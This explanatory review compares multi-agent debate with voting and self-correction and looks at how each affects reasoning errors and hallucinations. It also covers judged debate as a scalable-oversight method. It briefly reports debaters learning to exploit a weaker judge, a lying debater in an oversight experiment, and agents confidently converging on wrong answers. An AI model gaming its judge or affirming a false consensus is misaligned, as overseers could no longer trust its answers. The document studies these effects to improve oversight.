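# Debate between language models: whether it reduces reasoning errors and hallucinations, and what measures of uncertainty show

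## What is debate between language models, and what is it meant to achieve?

Debate between language models refers to procedures in which several copies of one model, or several different models, answer the same question and respond to one another's answers. It has two purposes, which are easily confused. One is to get better answers. The models read each other's work and revise their own, which should leave fewer mistakes than a single attempt. The other is supervision, in which the models argue in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who must decide which answer to accept. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes these as debate for answer generation and debate for oversight.

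Du, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the best-known procedure for answer generation, called multi-agent debate, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several language-model instances, called agents, first answer independently. Each agent then reads what the others wrote and answers again, for one or more rounds. Only the text each agent receives changes between rounds, since the models are not retrained.

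With copies of a single model, this would be pointless if the model gave the same answer every time. It doesn't.

### Why one model gives several answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The software can instead always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding), but chat systems usually sample. Each token picked changes the probabilities for the next one, so two runs on the same question can diverge in the first sentence and end with different answers.

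In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood and treat it as a special case of the errors that language models make. They attribute hallucinations partly to the incentives that tests create. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model tuned to score well on them will guess. A reasoning error is a wrong step between the question and the answer, such as a misread condition, an invalid inference or a slip in multiplication. The two categories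 overlap. For example, miscounting the Ds in a word from the prompt looks like a reasoning error, but it also fits the definition of an intrinsic hallucination, which is one that contradicts the user's prompt.

Still, the distinction matters for debate. An agent can check each line of another agent's derivation against the problem, because everything it needs is on the page. But it can check an invented birthday only against its own stored knowledge, which came from the same training if the agents are copies of one model. If the copies give different dates, that is some evidence of guessing, but it doesn't show which date is right, if either is.

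### Taking a vote

The simplest way to use this variation is majority voting, which collects several answers to the same question and takes the most common one, without any discussion. When one model supplies all the answers, this is called self-consistency, a term from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022). They prompted a model to write out its reasoning, sampled 40 solutions to each question and counted only the final answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%.

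The method assumes that correct solutions agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. A problem often has several valid routes to its one correct answer, whereas faulty solutions tend to contain different mistakes and reach different answers.

When agents that err all give the same wrong answer, a majority vote amplifies whichever answer the model already leans towards, so it lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. Suppose three agents answer independently, each with probability *p* of being right, and any wrong answers are identical. The vote is right when at least two agents are right, which happens with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). This is 78.4% for *p* = 0.7, which is better than a single agent, but 35.2% for *p* = 0.4, which is worse. With 41 agents and *p* = 0.4, the vote is right only about 10% of the time.

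Voting has two further limits. It cannot return an answer that no agent gave, and it works only when matching answers can be counted. Two biographies of the same scientist, for example, will almost never match word for word. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. Debate is meant to overcome these limits by letting the agents see each other's reasoning, which a vote discards.

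### One debate, step by step

Du and colleagues show a debate between two copies of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, about a math problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and the problem asks for the total number of gems. There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the correct answer is 595. GPT-3.5 was weak by current standards, which makes its mistakes easy to follow.

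The debate starts with each agent answering before it sees any other agent's output. Agent 2 worked through the problem correctly and answered 595. Agent 1 called the number of rubies *x* but subtracted the 35 in the wrong place, writing the number of emeralds as 2(*x* − 35). This gave it a total of 3*x* + 105 but no value for *x*. It tried a few numbers, settled on 40 without justification, and answered 225.

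The software then sends each agent a revision prompt containing the other agent's full solution and a request. For word problems, the request is "Using the solutions from other agents as additional information, can you provide your answer". The prompt then repeats the problem and specifies the format of the reply. It doesn't ask the agent to look for mistakes or defend a position, so the procedure is closer to an exchange of solutions than to a debate.

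In the second round, Agent 2 kept its answer of 595. Agent 1 changed its ruby count to 140 but carried its earlier error over to the emeralds, computing 2 × 140 − 35 = 245 and arriving at 560. The software gave each agent the other's new solution and prompted both again. In the third round, both agents answered 595.

If the agents still disagree at the end, the final answer is the one given by the majority, according to the 2024 conference version of the paper (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024). A majority vote needs at least three agents, because two that disagree would tie. The standard set-up in that work is three agents and two rounds, counting the initial answers as the first. In one example, the agents had to evaluate 3 + 7 × 9 + 19 − 21 × 18. Their initial answers were 378, −351 and −357, all wrong. After reading one another's responses, two agents answered −293, which is correct, and the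 third answered 19. The vote therefore gave the correct answer, which a vote on the initial answers could not have done.

The same paper also includes a debate that ended in a wrong answer. In the problem, Courtney says a concert audience numbered 48, and Kelly says this overstates the true figure by 20%. The true figure is 40, since 40 plus 20% of 40 is 48. In the 2023 transcript, the first agent initially got this right, while the second subtracted 20% from 48 and got 38.4. In the second round, the first agent wrote that its partner's method was incorrect and that it would keep its own, but then calculated 48 × 0.8 = 38.4. By the third round, both agents had rounded this to 38 and agreed on it. The first agent's change from a correct answer to a wrong one is called a flip, as is a change from wrong to correct. The final result is called a wrong consensus, which means that all agents agree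 on an incorrect answer.

Agents can also reach the right answer with bad reasoning. In another transcript, John arm-wrestles 20 people and beats 80% of them, and the agents initially answer that he lost 25 times and 4 times. The agent that answered 25 switched to 4, which is correct. But in its explanation, it first said the calculation that led to 4 contained an error, then repeated that calculation and endorsed the result. Someone who read only the final answers would count this as a successful correction, but it is much less clear whether one agent had found the other's mistake.

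### The general form

Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost*, write the procedure down in a way that covers most variants. There are *N* agents and a problem *x*. In round *t*, agent *i* samples a response

*y*ᵢ,ₜ ~ π_θᵢ(· | *x*, *c*ᵢ,ₜ),

where π_θᵢ is the language model behind that agent and *c*ᵢ,ₜ is its context, meaning the other agents' responses plus any instructions. In round 0 the context is usually empty, so the initial answers are ordinary independent samples. After the last round a function turns all the final responses into one output. Majority voting is the usual choice; some designs hand the job to another language model.

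A designer can vary what each symbol stands for. A debate is same-model if all the π_θᵢ are the same model, and mixed-model otherwise. Du and colleagues mostly ran same-model debates, but also tried debates between ChatGPT and Google's Bard on 20 word problems. The context can include all the peers' responses or only some, in full or summarized. The designer can also assign the agents roles, such as professor or mathematician.

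As the notation shows, a debate has two steps that can each raise accuracy, the exchange between agents and the final vote. Accuracy figures for debate need careful interpretation because the vote would help somewhat even if the agents learned nothing from each other. Qiao and colleagues therefore removed the vote from their experiments and measured individual accuracy, the share of single agents' answers that are correct. Du and colleagues kept the vote but used voting alone as one of their baselines, and they reported that debate did better on arithmetic and word problems.

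### The other debate: persuading a judge

Five years earlier, three researchers at OpenAI had used the word "debate" for something quite different. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a problem of supervision. Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments of their output, but this fails once a task is too hard for people to tell good output from bad. Researchers now call this the problem of scalable oversight, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines as supervising AI systems that are more intelligent than humans.

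The 2018 proposal is a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and the agents train by playing against each other for the judge's verdict. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, honesty is the winning strategy, and training should push the agents towards it.

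"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed all these considerations alone but can weigh each one as it comes up, and the agents have a strong incentive to raise the ones that matter.

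A more exact argument comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge cannot count them, but Alice must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two halves is false too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about thirty splits, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. More generally, Irving and colleagues show that a judge with limited (polynomial) computing time, listening to two perfect debaters, can settle any question in the class PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who merely checks one agent's answer can settle only questions in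 the class NP, which computer scientists widely believe to be much smaller. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and say that whether real people judge well enough is an empirical question.

Under the original rules of this proposal, each agent picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one, though descriptions often have them arguing assigned, opposite sides. Only the experiments assign one agent to lie, to test whether the honest agent wins. In the first experiment, the debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier that could not see the rest. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time from six pixels chosen by an honest debater and a liar. The second figure fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a false digit in advance and stick to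 it.

The two kinds of debate differ most in whether an agent should stick to its answer. In the 2018 game, an agent that switches to a new answer halfway through has admitted defeat and should lose, whereas the 2023 procedure is meant to get agents to drop bad answers. They are also used at different stages. Judged debate, the 2018 kind, is primarily a training method, and Irving and colleagues note that a finished system can simply state its answer without debating. Multi-agent debate, the 2023 kind, leaves the model unchanged and is run again for every question. Du and colleagues call the 2018 work the most similar to their own, and say it differs in having humans assess the debate and determine safety.

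The two designs can also be combined. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models cooperate to narrow a complicated disagreement to a simpler point, which a weaker judge then checks.

### What each would have to show

Judged debate is meant to help judges decide more accurately than they would without it. Carro and colleagues tested this by asking each judge to choose between two statements before and after seeing a debate. People improved, but weaker language models mostly did not. Any competent explanation might produce a similar gain, so researchers also compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed.

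It also matters which mistakes the judge stops making. Approving a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it rewards the flawed reasoning behind the answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) have a weaker model label a stronger model's answers as correct or incorrect. They score the two labels separately and average the results, because a judge that approved everything would otherwise look accurate whenever most answers were right.

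Multi-agent debate usually has no judge, so it counts as oversight only if the exchange itself exposes or corrects errors without outside help. It corrects errors if agents change wrong answers to correct ones more often than the reverse, and if the final answers are more accurate than a simple vote on the initial ones. Exposing errors is a weaker requirement, which debate can meet when the agents still disagree at the end, because a person then knows which question to check. If the agents agree on a wrong answer, debate has neither corrected the error nor left a disagreement that might have revealed it. Du and colleagues observed such cases, and noted that agents would confidently affirm the incorrect answer they had converged on.

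Most of the evidence on mathematics comes from multi-agent debate, so it helps show whether agents can correct one another, not whether a supervisor can rely on a debate to judge work beyond their own ability. This is largely for convenience, since a mathematics problem usually has one numerical answer, which makes it easy for a program to check answers against a key and count the agents' votes. Judged debate needs debaters to have an advantage over the judge, and researchers have often created one by hiding a text from the judge, which suits reading comprehension better than algebra. Elasky and colleagues note that Kenton and colleagues did include mathematics in their 2024 tests of weak judges. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues that trained debaters with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit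 the judge.

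## Do models that debate make fewer errors and false statements?

Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate reduced both reasoning errors and false statements. They ran most of their experiments with three copies of GPT-3.5 over two rounds, on six tasks.

Three of the tasks tested reasoning. The agents had to evaluate 100 arithmetic expressions, such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, and solve 100 word problems from GSM8K. They also proposed White's 14th move in 300 chess games, and the chess program Stockfish scored each proposal. The other tasks tested what Du and colleagues called factuality. The agents wrote short biographies of 524 computer scientists and answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many academic subjects. In 100 chess positions, they also had to name a square to which a given piece could legally move.

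| Task | Single answer | Self-reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (% correct) | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K word problems (% correct) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Best chess move (Stockfish score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies (% accuracy) | 66.0 | 68.3 | not run | 73.8 |
| MMLU (% correct) | 63.9 | 57.7 | not run | 71.1 |
| Legal chess move (% correct) | 29.3 | 38.8 | not run | 45.2 |

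In self-reflection, one model criticized its own answer and then tried again. This helped with arithmetic and chess but lowered accuracy on word problems and MMLU. Debate scored highest on every task, but some of the samples are small. On GSM8K, it beat voting by four problems out of 100, which is within the paper's error margins.

Du and colleagues left voting out of the factual tasks because they considered individual responses hard to compare. That is true of biographies, but MMLU answers are single letters, which are easy to count. Their evidence on factuality therefore doesn't separate the effect of debate from the effect of asking three times.

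They also varied the design of the debate. Accuracy on arithmetic rose with more agents, and with more rounds up to about four. Telling the agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician raised the MMLU score from 71.1% to 74.2%. In the small test with two different models, Bard alone solved 11 of 20 word problems, ChatGPT alone 14, and the two together 17.

### How a biography gets its score

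A biography has no single correct answer, so the result depends heavily on the scoring method. Du and colleagues took a list of facts about each scientist from Wikipedia. They showed ChatGPT the generated biography with one fact at a time and asked whether the two were consistent, with "yes", "no" and "uncertain" as the possible replies. They excluded facts that received an "uncertain" reply when calculating accuracy.

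This method catches an invented claim only if a listed fact contradicts it. If a biography credits someone with an imaginary prize and the list doesn't mention prizes, the score stays the same. Du and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Leaving things out can also raise the score without giving the reader any new information. A biography that names the wrong university for someone's doctorate should get a "no". If it doesn't mention the doctorate at all, ChatGPT has reason to reply "uncertain", which removes the fact from the calculation. Deleting the incorrect sentence then improves the score.

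When the model was uncertain about a fact, different agents tended to give different versions of it, and they often dropped it during the debate. In other cases they converged on one version, which was more accurate on the whole but not always correct. Du and colleagues don't say how much of the rise from 66.0% to 73.8% came from corrections and how much from omissions. Both reduce false statements, but an omission leaves out information the reader may want, such as where the scientist studied.

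Asking the agents how sure they were did not help, because they expressed high confidence in each version. How easily they could be persuaded during the debate was more informative, and Du and colleagues suggest using this "ease of persuasion" as a measure of confidence. When every copy gave the same fact from the start, it was very hard to talk any of them out of it. But a model can be consistently wrong, and debate then does little to correct the error.

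### Answers to check and answers to remember

Two of Du and colleagues' MMLU examples illustrate the difference. In one, someone writes a positive whole number on each face of a cube and labels each corner with the product of the three faces that meet there. The corner labels add up to 1001, and the agents have to find the sum of the faces. The corner total equals the product of the sums of the three pairs of opposite faces. Since 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13, those sums are 7, 11 and 13, and the faces add up to 31. One of the three agents gave this answer at first, and all three gave it after reading each other's responses.

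The other example asks how a clinician can detect an enlarged submandibular salivary gland: by feeling inside the mouth, from outside, or both, or only with an X-ray. An agent that misremembers the anatomy needs a better-informed agent or a textbook.

MMLU contains both kinds of question, so a higher score on it doesn't show that agents corrected wrongly recalled facts. The chess-legality task, which Du and colleagues also count as factual, is more like the cube puzzle, because an agent can check a move against the rules.

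If three copies of a model have learned the same falsehood, they agree from the start, and the revision prompt then shows each copy two more statements of it. Using different models reduces this risk, but perhaps by less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They agree more when they come from the same developer or share a base architecture, and also when both are accurate, so the mistakes that better models still make are more alike.

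### Fact-checking with the evidence supplied

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested how agents perform when they are given the evidence. They ran the test in November 2026 on 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. For each claim, every procedure received the same passages, which mixed the fact-checkers' evidence with passages about other claims, and none could search for more. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information.

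They compared a single model, a vote over five readings by that model, a single larger model, and a procedure called a Tribunal. In the Tribunal, an advocate and a challenger each propose findings backed by quotations from the packet, and software checks that the quotations are real. An auditor then judges what each quotation shows, without being told which side it was meant to help. The software derives a verdict from the findings that survive, or abstains if none do. The comparison tests whether dividing the work among several agents reduces error when all of them have the same information. The Tribunal differs from the multi-agent debate Du and colleagues designed because no agent revises its answer after reading another's.

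The single model, with 9 billion parameters, gave the correct verdict on 186 claims. The vote over five readings was correct on 196, and the Tribunal built from the same model was correct on 164. A single model from the same family with three times as many parameters was correct on only 156. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it reached one, and the single model's otherwise, gave 195 correct verdicts.

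These totals penalize cautious answers. The Tribunal abstained on 132 claims, and the larger model often replied that it had too little information. One claim named two men imprisoned for throwing bacon at a mosque, but the evidence described only the crime and the sentence, not the names. The smaller model, like the fact-checkers, accepted the evidence as support, while the larger one declined to decide. Pavlíček and colleagues caution that they developed the prompt with the smaller model.

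Counting only false verdicts (incorrect answers of "supported", "refuted" or "conflicting") almost reverses the order. The larger model gave 28, the Tribunal 36, the vote 49 and the smaller model 50. Extra roles reduced false statements mainly by making the system reach a verdict less often. When the Tribunal did reach a verdict, it was right 78% of the time, against 75% for the single model.

Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the relevant evidence and left only the passages about other claims. The smaller model still reached a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the Tribunal on 38. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The remaining passages included an unrelated one about a prank website called React 365. The advocate and the challenger both quoted it accurately but treated it as refuting the claim, the auditor agreed, and the Tribunal returned "refuted".

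Models from different companies often misread the evidence in the same way. Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and Google's Gemma, each working alone, both gave the wrong verdict on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of those.

Some debate systems search for evidence. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), agents search for new documents during the debate. The system outperformed competing debate methods on four fact-verification datasets and two sets of medical questions. *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (2025) also combines debate with retrieval, and adds a challenger that answers from its own knowledge before a judge model picks the final answer.

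### False statements from memory

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, reran Du and colleagues' biography task more carefully. They had 23 open models write biographies of 40 computer scientists, both alone and in three-round debates between three copies of the same model. They split each biography into claims, and three models that had taken no part in the debates compared every claim with a reference article. This catches at least some of the false additions that the 2023 method missed. The score is the share of correct claims among those that the article either supported or contradicted.

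Debate raised the average score from 54.6% to 55.6%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Scores rose for 13 models and fell for 10. The entire average gain came from one model, Ministral-3-8B, which went from 31.4% to 55.9%.

Pooling the claims from nine independently written biographies gave a much higher score of 64.6%. Ferreira and colleagues explain that pooling inflates this number, since one bad draft matters less among nine. The reference articles are also short, and the score leaves out most of the claims because the checking models could not verify them. Some models declined to write about people they didn't recognize, which raised their scores. Even so, the large gain from 2023 has not reappeared under stricter scoring, which is a reason to doubt that debate corrects errors in models' factual recall.

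A correct final answer can also come with false statements in the explanation. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) looked for these directly. It compared a single model with three arrangements of several copies. In one arrangement, three agents debated over two rounds, and then another copy wrote the final answer. The tests covered four models on three clinical tasks, with 200 items each.

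For the medical exam questions, a separate model checked each claim in the explanation against a human-written solution and, if that didn't settle it, against medical textbooks. A claim counted as a hallucination if these sources contradicted it or could neither confirm nor refute it. The second condition may count true claims as hallucinations because the textbooks don't cover them, and Jang and colleagues treat the resulting rate as an upper bound.

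Debate lowered the share of hallucinated claims from 15.3% to 14.3% for GPT-5.4-mini, but raised it from 29.7% to 35.1% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Across all models, tasks and arrangements, debate was compared with a single model 36 times. Hallucination clearly fell in four comparisons, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly rose in eight, all with other models. Yet task scores rose in 23 of the 36. A group of agents can therefore pick the right option more often without explaining it more truthfully, and the improved score would mislead a doctor who relies on the explanation.

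Increasing the number of agents from three to seven raised the hallucination rate in five of six comparisons on the exam questions, though only by about half a percentage point on average. Using a better model helped much more. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write the final answer after Llama agents had drafted and refined it, the share of claims that the sources contradicted fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. But GPT-5.4-mini working alone had a rate of 4.2%, so the Llama agents' work did not improve its accuracy.

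Jang and colleagues then gave each model a list of its own false claims, along with the reference text that contradicted each one. GPT-5.4-mini's rewritten explanations contained 53% fewer contradicted claims. Llama-3.2-3B showed no measurable improvement, which suggests that it couldn't make use of the evidence.

### Debate against a single answer

The results for short answers are more favorable. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, debate raised average accuracy compared with a single answer from 87.9% to 91.2% on GSM8K, from 69.9% to 76.5% on MMLU, and from 72.6% to 78.3% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. The MMLU gain is close to what Du and colleagues found with GPT-3.5. Accuracy on simple arithmetic hardly changed, since most of the models already got everything right.

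Weak models benefit most from debate. More than half of the average gain on GSM8K came from the two models with the lowest scores, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Llama-3.2-3B went from 46% to 78%. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because the strongest ones have almost no room to improve on these tests, so their results provide little evidence about how debate affects a leading model on problems that are hard for it.

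Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, ran Du and colleagues' procedure with five models on seven text datasets, sampling 500 questions from each. They conclude that debate helps more with reasoning than with knowledge. Averaged over the five models, debate beat a direct answer by 4.9 percentage points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 1.4 points on MMLU. But debate gained only 1.8 points on GSM-Hard, which is also mathematics, and 3.9 on a harder version of MMLU. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, debate did worse than a direct answer with all five models.

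The form of the debate also matters. Li and colleagues tested a version in which one agent must oppose the other. With Llama-3.1-8B, this version averaged 38.2% accuracy across the seven datasets, compared with 51.0% for a direct answer and 53.9% for the cooperative procedure.

Li and colleagues found that agents tended to reinforce one another's errors instead of correcting them, which they call collective delusion. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured a related effect in three small open models by comparing debate with a control in which each agent reconsidered its answer the same number of times without seeing the others' answers. After three rounds, wrong consensus was more common in debate than in the control, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model. For two of the models, debate was only about one point more accurate than a vote on the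 initial answers, and the gain for the third was inconclusive.

Debate usually gives more correct answers than a single attempt on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, at least with small and mid-sized models. There is no comparable evidence that it reliably removes false statements from longer text. A single attempt is also a weak comparison, because three agents debating for three rounds write nine responses to each question. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, a majority vote over nine independent responses did about as well as debate.

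## Does debate beat voting or a second attempt at the same cost?

Debate's gains over a single answer could come from the final vote or from the extra attempts. Researchers isolate the effect of the exchange by comparing debate with the same agents voting on their initial answers, or with agents that revise their answers alone. They also have to account for the computation each procedure uses, because debating agents read and write far more text than agents that only vote.

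### Voting on the initial answers

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran debates between five copies of one model on seven benchmarks. The benchmarks were arithmetic, GSM8K, two MMLU subjects (professional medicine and formal logic), two tests of everyday reasoning (HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA), and HH-RLHF, a set of human judgments about which of two chatbot replies is better.

The experiments used three debate layouts. In the first, every agent reads all the other agents' answers; in the second, each agent reads only some of them; in the third, a central agent collects the answers and writes the update. The table shows average accuracy across the benchmarks, with debate accuracy measured after two rounds of exchange.

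| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Debate, each agent reads all others | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, each agent reads some others | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Debate through a central agent | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Majority vote on initial answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Voting scored highest with both models. It needed five responses per question, while debate with two rounds of exchange, in which every agent reads all the others' answers, needed 15. Longer debates did worse. With Qwen, the average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five, which is below the score for a single answer. Choi and colleagues' own results don't support their claim that debate consistently outperforms a single agent.

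Much of voting's lead over debate comes from calculation problems. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 99% by voting, 81% with a single answer and only 76% after debating, so debate must have overturned many correct majorities. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen averaged 73.4% with debate and 73.2% with voting. Llama averaged 67.2% with debate and 69.7% with voting on those six, and the largest gap was on the math benchmark GSM8K. Outside mathematics, then, debate added little to a vote, though these results don't show that it does much harm. Choi and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, debate leaves an agent's expected belief in the correct answer unchanged.

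Assigning roles to the agents slightly changed how debate compared with voting. For GSM8K, Choi and colleagues told the Qwen agents to act as an assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer. Voting got 93.7% and debate 80.3%. For the medical questions, the roles included a doctor and a psychologist, and debate got 84.2% and voting 82.4%. Debate had also been about a percentage point ahead on these questions without roles, so it may have a small advantage on medical questions.

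Voting isn't available for free text, so Choi and colleagues tried debate on summaries of news articles. They scored the best agent in each round by how many words its summary shared with a reference summary. The best agent scored 0.276 working alone and 0.283 after three rounds of debate, which is hardly a difference.

### Revising without the others

An agent in a debate gets a second attempt at the question, which may help regardless of what its peers wrote. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this with teams of ten identical agents over three rounds, including the round of initial answers.

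In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine agents' answers, with up to 140 tokens of reasoning from each. In the self-correction condition, each agent received a similar request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In the noise condition, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems, to check whether any long prompt would have the same effect as debate. All three conditions ended with a vote among the ten agents.

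The problems came from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and less common numbers, and from five difficult MMLU subjects, including college physics and econometrics. The last two columns give the input and output tokens per problem.

| Test and model | Single (%) | Debate (%) | Noise (%) | Self-correction (%) | Debate tokens | Self-correction tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
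| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six comparisons and used less than half the tokens. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents did better after reading solutions to unrelated problems than after reading solutions to the problem they were solving. Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that the unrelated solutions may have contained useful arithmetic patterns.

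Debate did significantly worse than the best alternative with Qwen and Ministral on both GSM-Hard and MMLU (*p* < 0.01), but not with Llama (*p* = 0.155 on GSM-Hard and 0.131 on MMLU). These values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one procedure gets right and the other gets wrong. The evidence is probably weaker than they suggest, because the tests seem to pool three runs over the same questions, and repeated answers to one question aren't independent. Only Qwen on GSM-Hard had a large sample, of 1,017 problems, while the other five combinations of model and benchmark had 100 questions each.

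The limit on response length also affected the results. The first version of the MMLU test limited responses to 350 tokens, and by the third round 82% of Ministral's debate responses reached the limit before stating an answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut debate's deficit from 26.3 percentage points to 3.3. The GSM-Hard test kept the lower limit, and although almost all its answers were readable, the agents may still have had too few tokens to deal with nine other solutions.

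The main comparison doesn't include a plain vote on the initial answers. However, Bertalanič and Fortuna report that with Qwen on GSM-Hard, at least one of the ten agents was right in the first round only 39.7% of the time. A first-round vote could not have scored higher than that, yet the same agents reached 61.0% after revising alone. Voting therefore doesn't explain the whole improvement. The second and third attempts mattered a great deal, perhaps because the first prompt told agents to be concise and use at most four lines.

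To test whether a single agent could match debate by working longer, Bertalanič and Fortuna gave one agent ten times the usual token allowance and told it to check its work. On the MMLU questions, Qwen matched self-correction's 66.7% with only 619 tokens. They conclude that this approach does about as well as debate. That is true in most of their comparisons, but on GSM-Hard the single Qwen agent reached 43.5%, compared with 58.8% for debate.

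The clearest exception in debate's favor was a team of five Llama and five Ministral agents, which scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard by debating and 50.0% by self-correction. On MMLU, the same team scored 48.0% by debating and 54.5% by self-correction. A Qwen and Llama team scored slightly lower by debating than by self-correction on both tests. Each result comes from a single run on 100 questions.

### The bill for tokens and time

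Suppose *N* agents answer a question of *q* tokens, and each response takes *r* tokens. A vote uses *N*(*q* + *r*) tokens in total. In a debate with *T* rounds of exchange after the initial answers, the agents write *N*(*T* + 1) responses, which takes *N*(*T* + 1)*r* tokens. They also have to read. If every prompt contains the question and the latest response from each agent, including the reader's own, the prompts add up to

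*N*(*T* + 1)*q* + *TN*²*r*.

The *N*² appears because each of the *N* agents reads *N* responses. Some designs, including the one by Du and colleagues, also keep all earlier rounds in the prompt. The second term then becomes *N*²*rT*(*T* + 1)/2, so it also grows with the square of the number of rounds.

If three agents each answer a 100-token question and then exchange responses for two rounds, with every response 300 tokens long, they write 2,700 tokens. They read 6,300 tokens if prompts contain only the latest responses, or 9,000 if they contain the whole history, so the debate uses 9,000 or 11,700 tokens in total. A vote uses 1,200 tokens with three agents and 3,600 with nine. Ferreira and colleagues matched the number of responses by using a nine-response vote, but in this example debate would still use 2.5 or 3.25 times as many tokens as that vote. With 11,700 tokens, one could collect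 29 independent answers.

Bertalanič and Fortuna's figures show the same pattern. On GSM-Hard, debating Qwen agents wrote about as many tokens per problem as self-correcting ones (2,428 and 2,336) but read about five times as many (15,812 and 3,060). Showing each debating agent two random peers instead of nine reduced the total from 18,240 tokens to 8,251 without lowering accuracy, which was 59.7% with two peers and 58.8% with nine.

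*Think More or Read More?* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that, with a fixed token budget, debate can be more accurate than voting only if peers' messages raise the accuracy an agent can reach by enough to make up for the lost reasoning. Messages of *m* tokens from each of *n* − 1 peers leave an agent (*n* − 1)*m* fewer tokens for its own reasoning. The argument assumes that more room for reasoning improves answers, so it doesn't apply when agents have more room than they need.

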